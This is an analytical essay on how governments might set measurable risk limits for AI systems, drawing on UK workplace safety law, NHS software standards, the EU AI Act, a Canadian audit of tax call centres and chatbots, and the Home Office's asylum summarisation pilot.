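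In Edwards, the Court of Appeal held that this meant something narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses this test to decide whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adopts a precaution only if the benefits exceed the costs. ALARP favours safety more strongly. If C is the cost of a precaution and B the value of the harm it would prevent, the organisation must adopt it unless:

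C > g × B

Here g is greater than 1 and marks the point at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. This is a simplification, because HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives no fixed value for g and says no simple formula can settle the matter. The larger the initial risk, the more an organisation may have to spend relative to the benefit. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million for such calculations. At that value, a £3 million precaution that would prevent one death fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP might still require it.

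HSE's inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice instead of doing this calculation. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the employer has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice. HSE already applies the "reasonably practicable" test to AI that affects health and safety at work. That would cover an AI system that controls a factory machine, but not a chatbot's mistake about capital gains tax.

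### The bands for risk of death

ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could pass the test if every further precaution were hugely expensive. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore combines it with bands of risk. The figures below are for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society.

| Band | Risk of death per person per year | What follows |
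|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | The activity may continue if its risk is ALARP and someone reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though cheap and effective precautions remain a duty |

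The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE chose 1 in 1 million as the lower boundary because it is very small compared with the overall risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

The upper limit protects the individual. Without it, a large benefit to millions of people could justify exposing a few to extreme danger. Below the limit, costs and benefits matter more. HSE describes the figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and they cover only the risk of death.

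### From a failure rate to a risk

To use this approach, a department has to convert its failure rate into an amount of harm. Take an invented benefits and tax chatbot with 500,000 users, who ask it a million questions a year. Suppose 10% of its answers are inaccurate, and 1 in 1,000 of the inaccurate answers causes someone a serious financial loss. The expected number of serious losses is:

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 100 a year

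If each loss falls on a different person, that is one serious loss per 5,000 users. HSE's bands cover the risk of death, not the loss of money, so the department cannot use them to judge whether this is tolerable and has to set its own limit.

Suppose the department sets a limit of one serious loss per 50,000 users a year, which allows ten losses. It could reach the limit by raising accuracy from 90% to 99%, which might be very difficult. But if 5% of the questions, say those about property and large gifts, cause 90 of the 100 losses, the chatbot could send those questions to a helpline. That would also bring the losses down to ten, provided the helpline gets the answers right, and the chatbot would still answer the other 95%. A target based on accuracy alone would give the department no reason to treat those questions differently.

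Under ALARP, a department that meets the limit must still reduce risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose another check would prevent five of the ten remaining losses, each worth £20,000, for a total benefit of £100,000 a year. If the check cost £80,000, the department should clearly add it. At £200,000, ALARP might still require it, but £5 million would almost certainly be grossly disproportionate.

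Some users may also face a much higher risk than the average. If all 100 original losses fell on 20,000 people who asked about property, their risk would be 1 in 200. HSE describes a similar problem with domestic gas. The average risk of death in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk. A department that wants to protect individuals would therefore have to apply its limit to the most exposed group as well as to the average user.

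### The NHS standards

England's National Health Service already requires something close to a fixed risk limit, set before use, for its software. Two standards apply: DCB0129 to organisations that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 to those that deploy them. Both kinds of organisation must set out how they will judge whether a clinical risk is acceptable, keep a log of hazards, and appoint a clinician as safety officer. They must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The accompanying guidance combines the likelihood and severity of each hazard into a rating from 1 to 5, and treats the top two ratings as unacceptable.

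Research on AI systems that write up medical consultations shows the kind of evidence needed to set a limit on risk. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of these sentences. They also judged that 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts had been wrongly left out of the notes.

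The clinicians classed an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with about 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 from hallucinations. A hospital that checked only for hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

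The unit matters here too. Notes in this study averaged about 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence means roughly two hallucinations for every five notes. The 84 major hallucinations amount to almost one for every five notes. These totals combine 18 versions of the system, so the averages don't describe the best one. The researchers reduced major errors considerably by changing the system's instructions and the steps it followed. A hospital would need the figures for the version it planned to use, and an estimate of how often an error in a note harms a patient.

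### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts a similar duty into law for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help public authorities decide who gets benefits or asylum. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the system's foreseeable risks and reduce them until the residual risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

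The Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. In most cases the provider decides, and two providers of similar systems could set very different limits.

These duties were due to apply to uses such as benefits and asylum from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

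### Failure budgets

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) proposes the numbers that the Act leaves out. Bajaj argues that two uses of the same model can need very different limits, and that an organisation should assign each use to a class before it chooses a model. Each class has a failure budget, the largest number of failures allowed per 1,000 requests.

| Class of use | Failure budget per 1,000 requests | Examples |
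|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service, help with claims |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Document search, summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes |

Bajaj weights the failures by severity. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget that a system has used is:

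(weighted failures ÷ thousands of requests) ÷ budget

In one of Bajaj's examples, a credit system handles 100,000 requests and has failures with a total weight of 5. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of its budget of 1. The paper's table gives 50% and marks the system with a warning, apparently by mistake.

Under this scheme, the invented chatbot would fail with about 50 weighted failures per 1,000 requests, ten times the customer-facing budget, even if its 100 serious errors counted as critical and all its other errors as low-severity. But a chatbot with 1,600 critical failures in a million requests and no other failures would stay within the budget, at 4.8 weighted failures per 1,000, while causing 16 times as many serious losses as the first.

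This happens because a critical failure weighs only six times as much as a trivial one. Bajaj, a single independent researcher, says the budgets reflect practice in regulated industries but does not derive them. Setting different limits for different uses makes sense, but a department would need much larger weights for serious harm, or a separate limit on it.

### The UK government's risk scores

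Since September 2026, the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has told departments to set their risk appetite (how much risk they are willing to take) before they plan how to reduce the risks. Ideally, the departmental board should approve this risk appetite. The project team then scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores.

The toolkit's likelihood scale is too coarse for services with many users. Its lowest band covers everything under 5%, so a risk of 1 in 25 gets the same score as one of 1 in 25 million. The score also depends on how the team words the risk. In the invented example, the chance that a particular user suffers a serious loss within a year is 0.02%, which scores 1, but the chance that at least one user suffers one is almost 100%, which scores 5. If each loss is £20,000 or slightly more, the toolkit rates the impact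 as 4, so the same service scores either 4 or 20 out of 25.

Under the toolkit, levels of risk appetite should be "clearly defined and measurable", but most of its examples use words rather than numbers. A department with a "minimal" appetite accepts projects with a "low chance" of harming people's well-being, while a "cautious" one accepts those with "little chance". Departments can replace these examples, and would need to do so to set a measurable limit.

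### What AI developers have committed to

A department might hope to adopt a risk limit set by the company that trained its model. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

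Almost all the companies scored below 10% on defining a risk tolerance. The exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Most companies described in words the outcomes they want to prevent, and a few gave figures for severity. For example, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it does not say what probability of such an event it would accept.

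None of the 12 expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. A 1% chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people gives an expected ten deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million chance gives 0.001. A company that promises only to guard against events that kill 1,000 people could accept either probability. One drawback of multiplying is that it treats a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to ten certain deaths. HSE uses separate criteria for accidents that could kill many people at once, and an AI developer could do the same.

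Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Under some policies, companies judge risk partly by comparison with competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can do the same without breaking their own rules.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with strict private limits could score badly. The grading also required judgement, and it took place before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. These policies cover catastrophes, not wrong answers to claimants, so even one with a perfect score would not give a benefits department the limit it needs. The results still show that the companies building the most advanced models have mostly not taken the step that safety engineers put first.

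### Harms that resist a common scale

Critics of fixed limits point out that money and deaths are relatively easy to count, while many harms that matter to a government are not. The UK toolkit lists public trust, fairness and staff morale among the impacts that nobody can quantify, and tells teams to agree on a sensible score with experts. Multiplying that score by a likelihood does not measure lost trust.

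Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, offer a partial answer. They put a price on failures that have a reasonable one, such as a refund paid by mistake. For others, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability. An organisation then looks for the system with the greatest net value:

U − λC, subject to p_k ≤ ε_k for every critical failure k

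U is the value of the requests the system completes correctly. C is the cost of running it, including staff reviews and the expected cost of the priced failures, and λ converts costs into the same units as U. The probability of each critical failure, p_k, must stay below its own limit, ε_k, however much money the system saves.

This removes the need to decide how many mistaken refunds are as bad as one leaked medical record, but somebody still has to choose each ε. Abbas and colleagues describe suitable limits only in words, such as "extremely low" for severe clinical errors. The method also requires failures to be countable events with a probability, such as a leaked record. Loss of trust is harder to count because trust may decline gradually or collapse after one notorious mistake.

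HSE's own history shows that public concern can outweigh a low measured risk. After four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for commercial adventure activities, even though the past risk of death was low. HSE accepts that its limits may have to change to reflect such concerns. A department could likewise require every system to meet its limit, but still refuse one that did if there were other strong reasons. This reply is sensible, but it makes the limit less decisive than its supporters might hope.

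### False precision

The least certain figure in the invented example is the share of inaccurate answers that cause serious loss. A real department would probably have very little evidence for it. If the true share were anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the chatbot could cause between ten and 1,000 serious losses a year. That ranges from exactly the limit to 100 times the limit, and a single estimate of 100 losses would not show this range.

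To account for uncertainty, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a best estimate for each step that leads to harm. A computer simulation draws values from those ranges many thousands of times to show how likely different total losses are. A department could require at least 90% confidence that losses would stay below its limit, so that weak evidence counted against the system. People can also compare a numerical forecast with what later happened, which is much harder with a phrase such as "significant risk".

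The researchers acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check such models against. They don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption to the labour market. A separate problem is whether any practical amount of testing can show that a failure is very rare.

HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite". Most British industries do far better than the limits require, and public concern often decides whether a risk is acceptable anyway. In industries with decades of experience, good practice may therefore do more to control risk than the limits do. Generative AI has much less established practice to rely on, so the case for an explicit limit is stronger.

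Even a rough number makes it easier to notice when an organisation lowers its standards. Google DeepMind's framework once called for stronger precautions if AI research accelerated substantially, for example to double its 2020–2024 pace. The next version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", a change that Stelling and colleagues were able to spot because the earlier version had given a number.

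### Who may set the limit

Setting a limit on risk partly means deciding whose losses are worth accepting for whose benefit, and technical expertise doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that. HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents, for example, comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study's reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

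*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that the Commission's draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", is unworkable if read strictly, because a provider can nearly always do a little more at some cost. The paper prefers the European Parliament's version, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits, and was more open about the value judgements involved. The court in Edwards used similar reasoning when it refused to demand everything physically possible.

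The final Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", but only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate information. Providers still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think such judgements need public legitimacy, which would require detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. A company that sells software for deciding benefit claims has an interest in a high limit on acceptable risk, and claimants bear most of the harm if the limit is too high.

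The UK toolkit relies on approval by the departmental board, which puts the decision with people accountable to ministers. But the board may also want the savings expected from the system. The UK Government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends that decision makers involve the public alongside the technical analysis, to find out what concerns people and why. The department in the invented chatbot example could do this by publishing its proposed limit before launch, stated as ten serious losses a year, and asking claimants and advice charities whether they would accept it.

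## The case for comparing AI with the staff and services it supplements

Claimants asked to accept ten serious losses a year might want to know how many people already lose money. Staff give wrong advice, and many callers never reach anyone. If the existing service would cause 150 serious losses among the same people, a department that rejects a chatbot that would cause 100 leaves 50 more people worse off. On this view, AI should be judged against the service people have now, not against perfection. The human baseline is the measured error rate of the people who do the task now.

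Paul Craig, a web developer in Ottawa, built a free tax chatbot called TaxGPT. He told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that people needing tax help face "a lot of bad options", such as waiting on hold or paying for good advice.

### What a fair comparison includes

The comparison has to cover people who get no answer as well as those who get a wrong one. Let r be the share of people who get an answer, e the share of those answers that are wrong, w the average cost of a wrong answer and u the average cost of getting none. The expected harm per person is:

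H = r × e × w + (1 − r) × u

Suppose 40% of callers to a helpline get through, 20% of the answers they get are wrong, a wrong answer costs £100 and no answer costs £10. The average harm is £14 per caller. A chatbot that answers 95% of people and gets 15% of its answers wrong does an average of £14.75 of harm. It is wrong less often than the staff, but it gives wrong answers to many people who would otherwise have had no answer. If getting no answer costs £20, perhaps because people miss a deadline, the helpline does £20 of harm and the chatbot £15.25. The department therefore needs to know what happens to callers who give up.

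The minister Ian Murray made this kind of comparison when he told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026), a consultancy paper hosted by the Public Sector Network, quotes the remark but gives no error rate for staff, and the published pilot results measure only the chatbot. Staff also may not be the right comparison. According to DSIT's record, the tool is meant to reduce reliance on manual search, so many users would otherwise have read the guidance themselves.

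Bearing & Course Advisory argues that a department should compare whole services, because an adviser can ask questions or refer a caller to a specialist. It describes a test in which someone earning £99,000 asked how a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. GOV.UK Chat reportedly said they would stay eligible, without mentioning that eligibility ends when adjusted net income exceeds £100,000. A good adviser would have asked about other income. The department would have to measure how many advisers would do so.

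### The Canadian audit

Between February and May 2025, auditors called the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres 167 times with general questions. Staff accurately answered 17% of the questions about individual taxes and just over half of those about benefits or business taxes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Only about a third of the answers about benefits or business taxes were complete.

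The auditors also listened to 153 recorded calls from the public, 51 in each area. Some were about the caller's own account, such as the status of a child benefit application.

| Area | Auditors' calls: general questions | Public's calls: general questions | Public's calls: account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% accurate | 50% accurate | 93% accurate |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
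| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Staff did much better on account questions about individual taxes and benefits, but not on those about business taxes. The 50% figure for general questions about individual taxes is very uncertain. Only about a fifth of answered calls are general, so the figure is probably based on about ten calls. The auditors' questions may also have been harder than the public's.

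The Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) points out that the 17% comes from only 50 calls. With so small a sample, the true figure for such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%, which would still be poor. The agency's own reviewers, who check more than 100,000 recorded calls a year, put accuracy at 92%, but about 80% of the agency's calls concern accounts. The auditors rechecked 51 of these reviews and found that the reviewers had missed errors and omissions. The reviewers had rated every business call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of those calls accurate and only 50% complete.

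The human baseline could therefore be 17% or 92%, depending on the questions and who marks the answers. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would be far better than the lower figure and slightly worse than the higher one. The agency's chatbot handles general questions, so it is fairer to compare it with the staff's results on those. But a department that chose its baseline after testing its chatbot could pick whichever figure suited it.

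These accuracy figures also leave out everyone who failed to get through. The agency received more than 32 million calls in 2024–25, and just over 10 million reached a member of staff, after an average wait of 31 minutes.

### Charlie and its replacement

The auditors also put six questions, two from each area, to Charlie, the agency's older rule-based chatbot. Charlie got two right, while publicly available AI tools, which the audit does not name, got five right.

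A member of parliament asked the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, how a specialised government tool could do worse than tools anyone can use. Hogan explained that Charlie contained only general information about personal income tax (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). The two business questions were therefore outside its design, but a message saying so would still have served a business owner better than a wrong answer.

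Six questions are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracy rates compatible with a result, runs from about 4% to 78% for two correct answers out of six, and from 36% to 99.6% for five out of six. The staff averaged about 42% across the three areas in the auditors' calls, which is within both ranges. The test is therefore weak evidence that the public tools were more accurate than Charlie, and it cannot show whether either was better or worse than the staff.

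Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reports that Charlie had cost over $18 million and received over 18 million questions, about a dollar per question. In November 2025 the CRA upgraded it to a generative chatbot, which the agency says was right about 90% of the time in tests before release. The agency said that without reviewing every transcript, it could not determine precisely how many live questions the new chatbot had answered correctly. But it could estimate the share from a sample. If the chatbot is about 90% accurate, checking 1,000 randomly chosen answers would give an estimate within about two percentage points of the true share, and the agency already reviews a hundred times as many phone calls.

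According to AllMind's news summary *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*, tax expert Joseph Devaney later held nine test conversations with the chatbot and found one plainly wrong response. The chatbot also struggled with vague questions, including one about reporting trusts. One error in nine is consistent with the agency's figure of 90% accuracy, but also with accuracy as low as 52%.

The evidence is better for AI Answers, a separate chatbot covering the whole Canadian government. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports that reviewers, with some help from automated scoring, checked 1,155 answers from its third trial and found 96.7% accurate. In the second trial, 95% of answers were accurate but only 80.5% were fully correct and useful, so a chatbot's score, like that of staff, depends on the measure used.

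These trials did not test staff on the same questions. A fair test would give staff and the chatbot the same questions, and the people marking the answers would not know which came from the chatbot. Some agencies lack reliable figures even on their chatbots' performance. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that the US Treasury's tax inspector found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable.

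### The chatbot people would use instead

Many people who don't use an official chatbot will ask ChatGPT or one of its competitors. An official chatbot could reduce harm by giving these people better answers, even if it was less accurate than a good adviser.

The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery-UK benchmark of more than 22,000 machine-written questions gives some idea of how good language models are as an alternative. The models were generally accurate, but all of them gave some answers that were badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could have sent a parent to court unnecessarily. Qwen3-32B wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that quality varied most on specialised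 or less common questions.

This supports giving people a chatbot that works from official pages, but the benchmark did not test GOV.UK Chat, so it can't show that GOV.UK Chat does better. The benchmark may also make consumer chatbots look worse than they are. The models it tested answered from memory, while many consumer chatbots can search the web. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model that few members of the public would choose, and newer models have replaced the leading ones in the study. The Open Data Institute has released its questions and code, so the government could run the same test on GOV.UK Chat and current consumer chatbots.

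### Whether to repair the service instead

AI can easily look good when the staff it is compared with perform very poorly. In CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), experts call it risky for the Canada Revenue Agency to turn to AI while its staff struggle to give accurate information.

Judging by the audit, much of the problem could be fixed. Accuracy and completeness made up only 9% of an employee's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. The agency spent over 130,000 hours reviewing calls, which led to just 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. It had also cut its contact centre staff by 22% in a year.

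One part of the baseline has since changed quickly. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), the agency added about 1,250 staff in autumn 2025, and the share of individual callers it served rose from 35% to over 80%. If 54% of answers were accurate throughout, the share of callers who got an accurate answer would have risen from 19% to 43%.

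A department should therefore compare a chatbot with both the existing service and what the same money could achieve through better staffing and training. If it used only the existing service, it could make the chatbot look better by letting the helpline get worse.

Supporters of the human baseline can reply that people need answers this year, and that some repairs help both staff and chatbots. When Canadian departments checked the responses from AI Answers, they found outdated instructions and gaps on their own web pages, and correcting a page helps everyone who relies on it. The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson wants simpler tax law as well as better use of chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026).

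This reply is good when a chatbot adds to a service, but weaker when it replaces staff. A department could partly address the problem by measuring the baseline before any cuts and setting a minimum accuracy for the chatbot, however bad the helpline is.

### The same mistake for everyone

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether giving a house to a sister is taxable. If each speaks to a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the number of people who get a wrong answer will average 100 and nearly always fall between 80 and 120. Now suppose they all ask one chatbot, which has a 10% chance of having the rule wrong and gives everyone the same answer. There is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is still 100, but the chatbot can cause a much larger failure.

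The Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports that its generative chatbot received more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. If 10% of its answers were inaccurate, it would have given about 66,000 inaccurate answers in under ten weeks. A mistake about a common question could account for thousands of them.

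Staff also make the same mistakes as each other, because they use the same training and reference material. When only 17% of answers are accurate, a few careless individuals are unlikely to be the cause. A chatbot's mistake is easier to correct than a staff member's, since one change can fix the answer for all future users, and stored conversations may show who received the wrong one. The Canadian auditors found that the agency did nothing to correct what a caller had been told, even after its own reviewers had identified the error.

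But someone has to notice a mistake before it can be fixed. Callers know that something is wrong when two advisers give them different answers, but people using a chatbot that repeats the same wrong answer don't get that warning.

### Mistakes that are harder to notice

An unsure adviser may hesitate, look something up or transfer the call. The auditors spent 27% of their time with staff on hold while advisers looked things up or transferred them. A chatbot's wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Computer Weekly cites the second International AI Safety Report, which found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or trust the system over their own judgement.

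Differences in how often people notice mistakes could reverse a comparison based on error rates. Suppose staff get 200 answers in 1,000 wrong and callers notice half of the mistakes, while a chatbot gets 120 in 1,000 wrong and users notice a tenth. The chatbot makes 40% fewer mistakes, but 108 of them go unnoticed, compared with 100 of the staff's.

Those figures are invented, and the audit did not measure how often callers notice errors. Advisers can sound confident when they are wrong, and a telephone caller usually has no written answer or link to check. A written answer may also help someone who has already acted on bad advice, because a saved conversation would be easier to prove than a phone call. The Canada Revenue Agency can cancel penalties and interest that resulted from its own incorrect information, according to *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), its briefing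 for a parliamentary hearing.

### Better on average, worse for some

A chatbot can be more accurate than staff on average and still make the service worse for a minority. Suppose staff are right 80% of the time for everyone, while a chatbot is right 92% of the time for the 90% of users who write in English and 60% of the time for the rest. The chatbot's average would be 88.8%, but users who don't write in English would get wrong answers 40% of the time instead of 20%.

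In the first trial of AI Answers, accuracy was lower for the 8.4% of questions in languages other than English and French. Location can also matter, because the mistake Full Fact found, applying one UK nation's rules to all four, is most likely to mislead people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The existing service doesn't treat everyone equally either. A half-hour wait is harder for someone who can't make personal calls at work. In one recorded call, a 90-year-old spent nine minutes trying to answer the agency's identity questions, until the employee said it was taking too long. A chatbot that gives general information without an identity check could help some of the people the telephone service fails.

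A department could compare the chatbot with the existing service separately for each group, and keep a staffed alternative for any group that would otherwise do worse. Getting enough data for each group is difficult. After the team behind AI Answers improved its translation and search, reviewers scored 94 answers in 22 other languages and found results similar to those in English and French. This is encouraging for the languages as a whole, but about four answers per language are too few to reveal a serious problem in any one of them.

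## The case that legal safeguards matter more than the failure rate

A department can show that its AI makes fewer mistakes than its staff and still treat someone unfairly. Suppose the government refuses a person's asylum claim because a summary of their interview left out that the police had tortured them. A 99% accuracy rate does not help that person. They need to know that an AI wrote the summary, see what it left out, have the mistake corrected, and appeal to a judge if necessary.

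When the state decides about a person's rights, many lawyers and rights groups care less about the failure rate than about four protections: notice that the state is using AI, reasons for the decision, a chance to correct errors and a right of appeal.

The protections can also reduce the harm that errors do. Let e be the share of summaries with a serious fault, and c the share of those faults that claimants find and get corrected before the decision. The share of cases in which a fault remains is:

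e × (1 − c)

If 15% of summaries are faulty and claimants get four in five of the faults corrected, 3% remain. To match that without corrections, the model would have to make one-fifth as many serious errors. Claimants are well placed to find omissions because they know what they said, although someone without a lawyer or much English might miss most of them. Safeguards also can't make up for a very bad tool. If half of all summaries were wrong, staff would spend much of their time dealing with corrections.

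### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on the countries people have fled. According to Open Rights Group, both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the leading ones. Both tools write new text instead of pointing to existing passages. Johari (2026), writing on a refugee law blog, objects that the summary reconstructs the claimant's account without showing where it departs from the original.

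The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. Caseworkers who had the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers recorded their own times, and the department chose offices that were available instead of a representative sample, so these figures are rough.

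Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. In a later survey, six of the 26 users who responded (23%) said they were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple.

The department did not publish a measured error rate for the search tool. It asked users how confident they were in the tool's accuracy, and two of the 39 who replied (5%) were not confident.

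The 9% figure covers every summary the tool produced, including the bad ones that were removed. Removing them probably improved the other results, though. The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and concluded that the tool had neither helped nor harmed their quality, but the caseworkers who made those decisions had seen only summaries that a specialist had approved.

The pilot tested the tool together with a full specialist check, which caseworkers do not have in live use. The specialists removed the bad summaries before caseworkers saw them, so the pilot could not have detected the harm those summaries would have caused. If 9% of the summaries in the 334 cases that caseworkers logged with the tool were bad, and one bad summary in ten led to a wrong decision, there would be about 30 bad summaries and three wrong decisions. Users' confidence would probably also have been lower if they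 had seen the 9% that the specialists removed, and the 23 minutes do not include the time specialists spent checking.

### Tracing the campaigners' findings

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summarisation tool to all caseworkers from April 2026. In a written parliamentary answer on 20 April, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the minister Alex Norris said the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use, so its full rollout must have come at the end of the month, unless the accounts conflict. When asked about error rates, Norris gave only the pilot results.

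Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but most of the evidence in its October 2026 report comes from the government. Two MPs tabled eleven written questions and received letters from two successive ministers, and the group also used replies to freedom of information requests. Some of the report's conclusions go beyond this evidence.

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the main figures from the full report. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed the first assessment. At a second stage, 30 of 56 summaries failed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, adds that 139 passed the first assessment and 45 failed. The other 19 were presumably flagged for a second look.

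| Finding | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 22% failed the first check, and 15% of the whole sample failed the second | Home Office disclosure | Official counts, but the pilot used a different test |
| Specialists checked 0.3% of summaries | Official count of 203, divided by the group's estimate of 70,000 cases | The true share may be higher |
| The Home Office does not tell claimants about the AI | Letter from the minister Anna Turley, August 2026 | Firm |
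| Testing of the search tool has stopped | Confirmed by Turley in August 2026 | Firm |
| Summaries have no quality assurance | The group's own conclusion | Overstated, since specialists checked 203 |

The 15% figure is the more cautious one because it counts only summaries that failed twice. With a random sample of 203, the true share could plausibly be from about 11% to 20%. The group calls both live figures significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the pilot used a different test. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, according to Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists find it no use for understanding a case or score it 2 or below for factual consistency.

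Specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a bad score on this measure. This is a serious gap in the test, because omissions caused most of the major errors in the study of AI-written medical notes. The live test may still catch some omissions indirectly, since specialists could call a summary useless because of what it omits.

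The 0.3% figure is weaker because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The group estimated 70,000 cases from the department's average monthly caseload. That estimate is probably too high, partly because it assumes four full months of use. *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), also states that fewer than 50,000 cases were waiting for an initial decision in November 2025. If the tool had written 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked 1% of them.

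Checking a 1% sample leaves nearly every faulty summary in use, even if it gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were faulty, specialists would have found about 30 of the 3,000 faulty ones. Caseworkers could report problems to an inbox, but Illingworth found that it had received only seven reports in four months. Either faulty summaries are much rarer than the sample suggests, or caseworkers usually don't notice or report them.

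There is even less evidence about the search tool. Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability varied. A survey in summer 2025, when the search tool was the main approved AI tool in use, asked caseworkers about the AI tools they had used. About half of those who gave a view agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and about 15% disagreed.

### The legal opinion

In March 2026, the campaign group Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. No court has ruled on its arguments. The barristers worked from public information, before the summarisation tool's full rollout.

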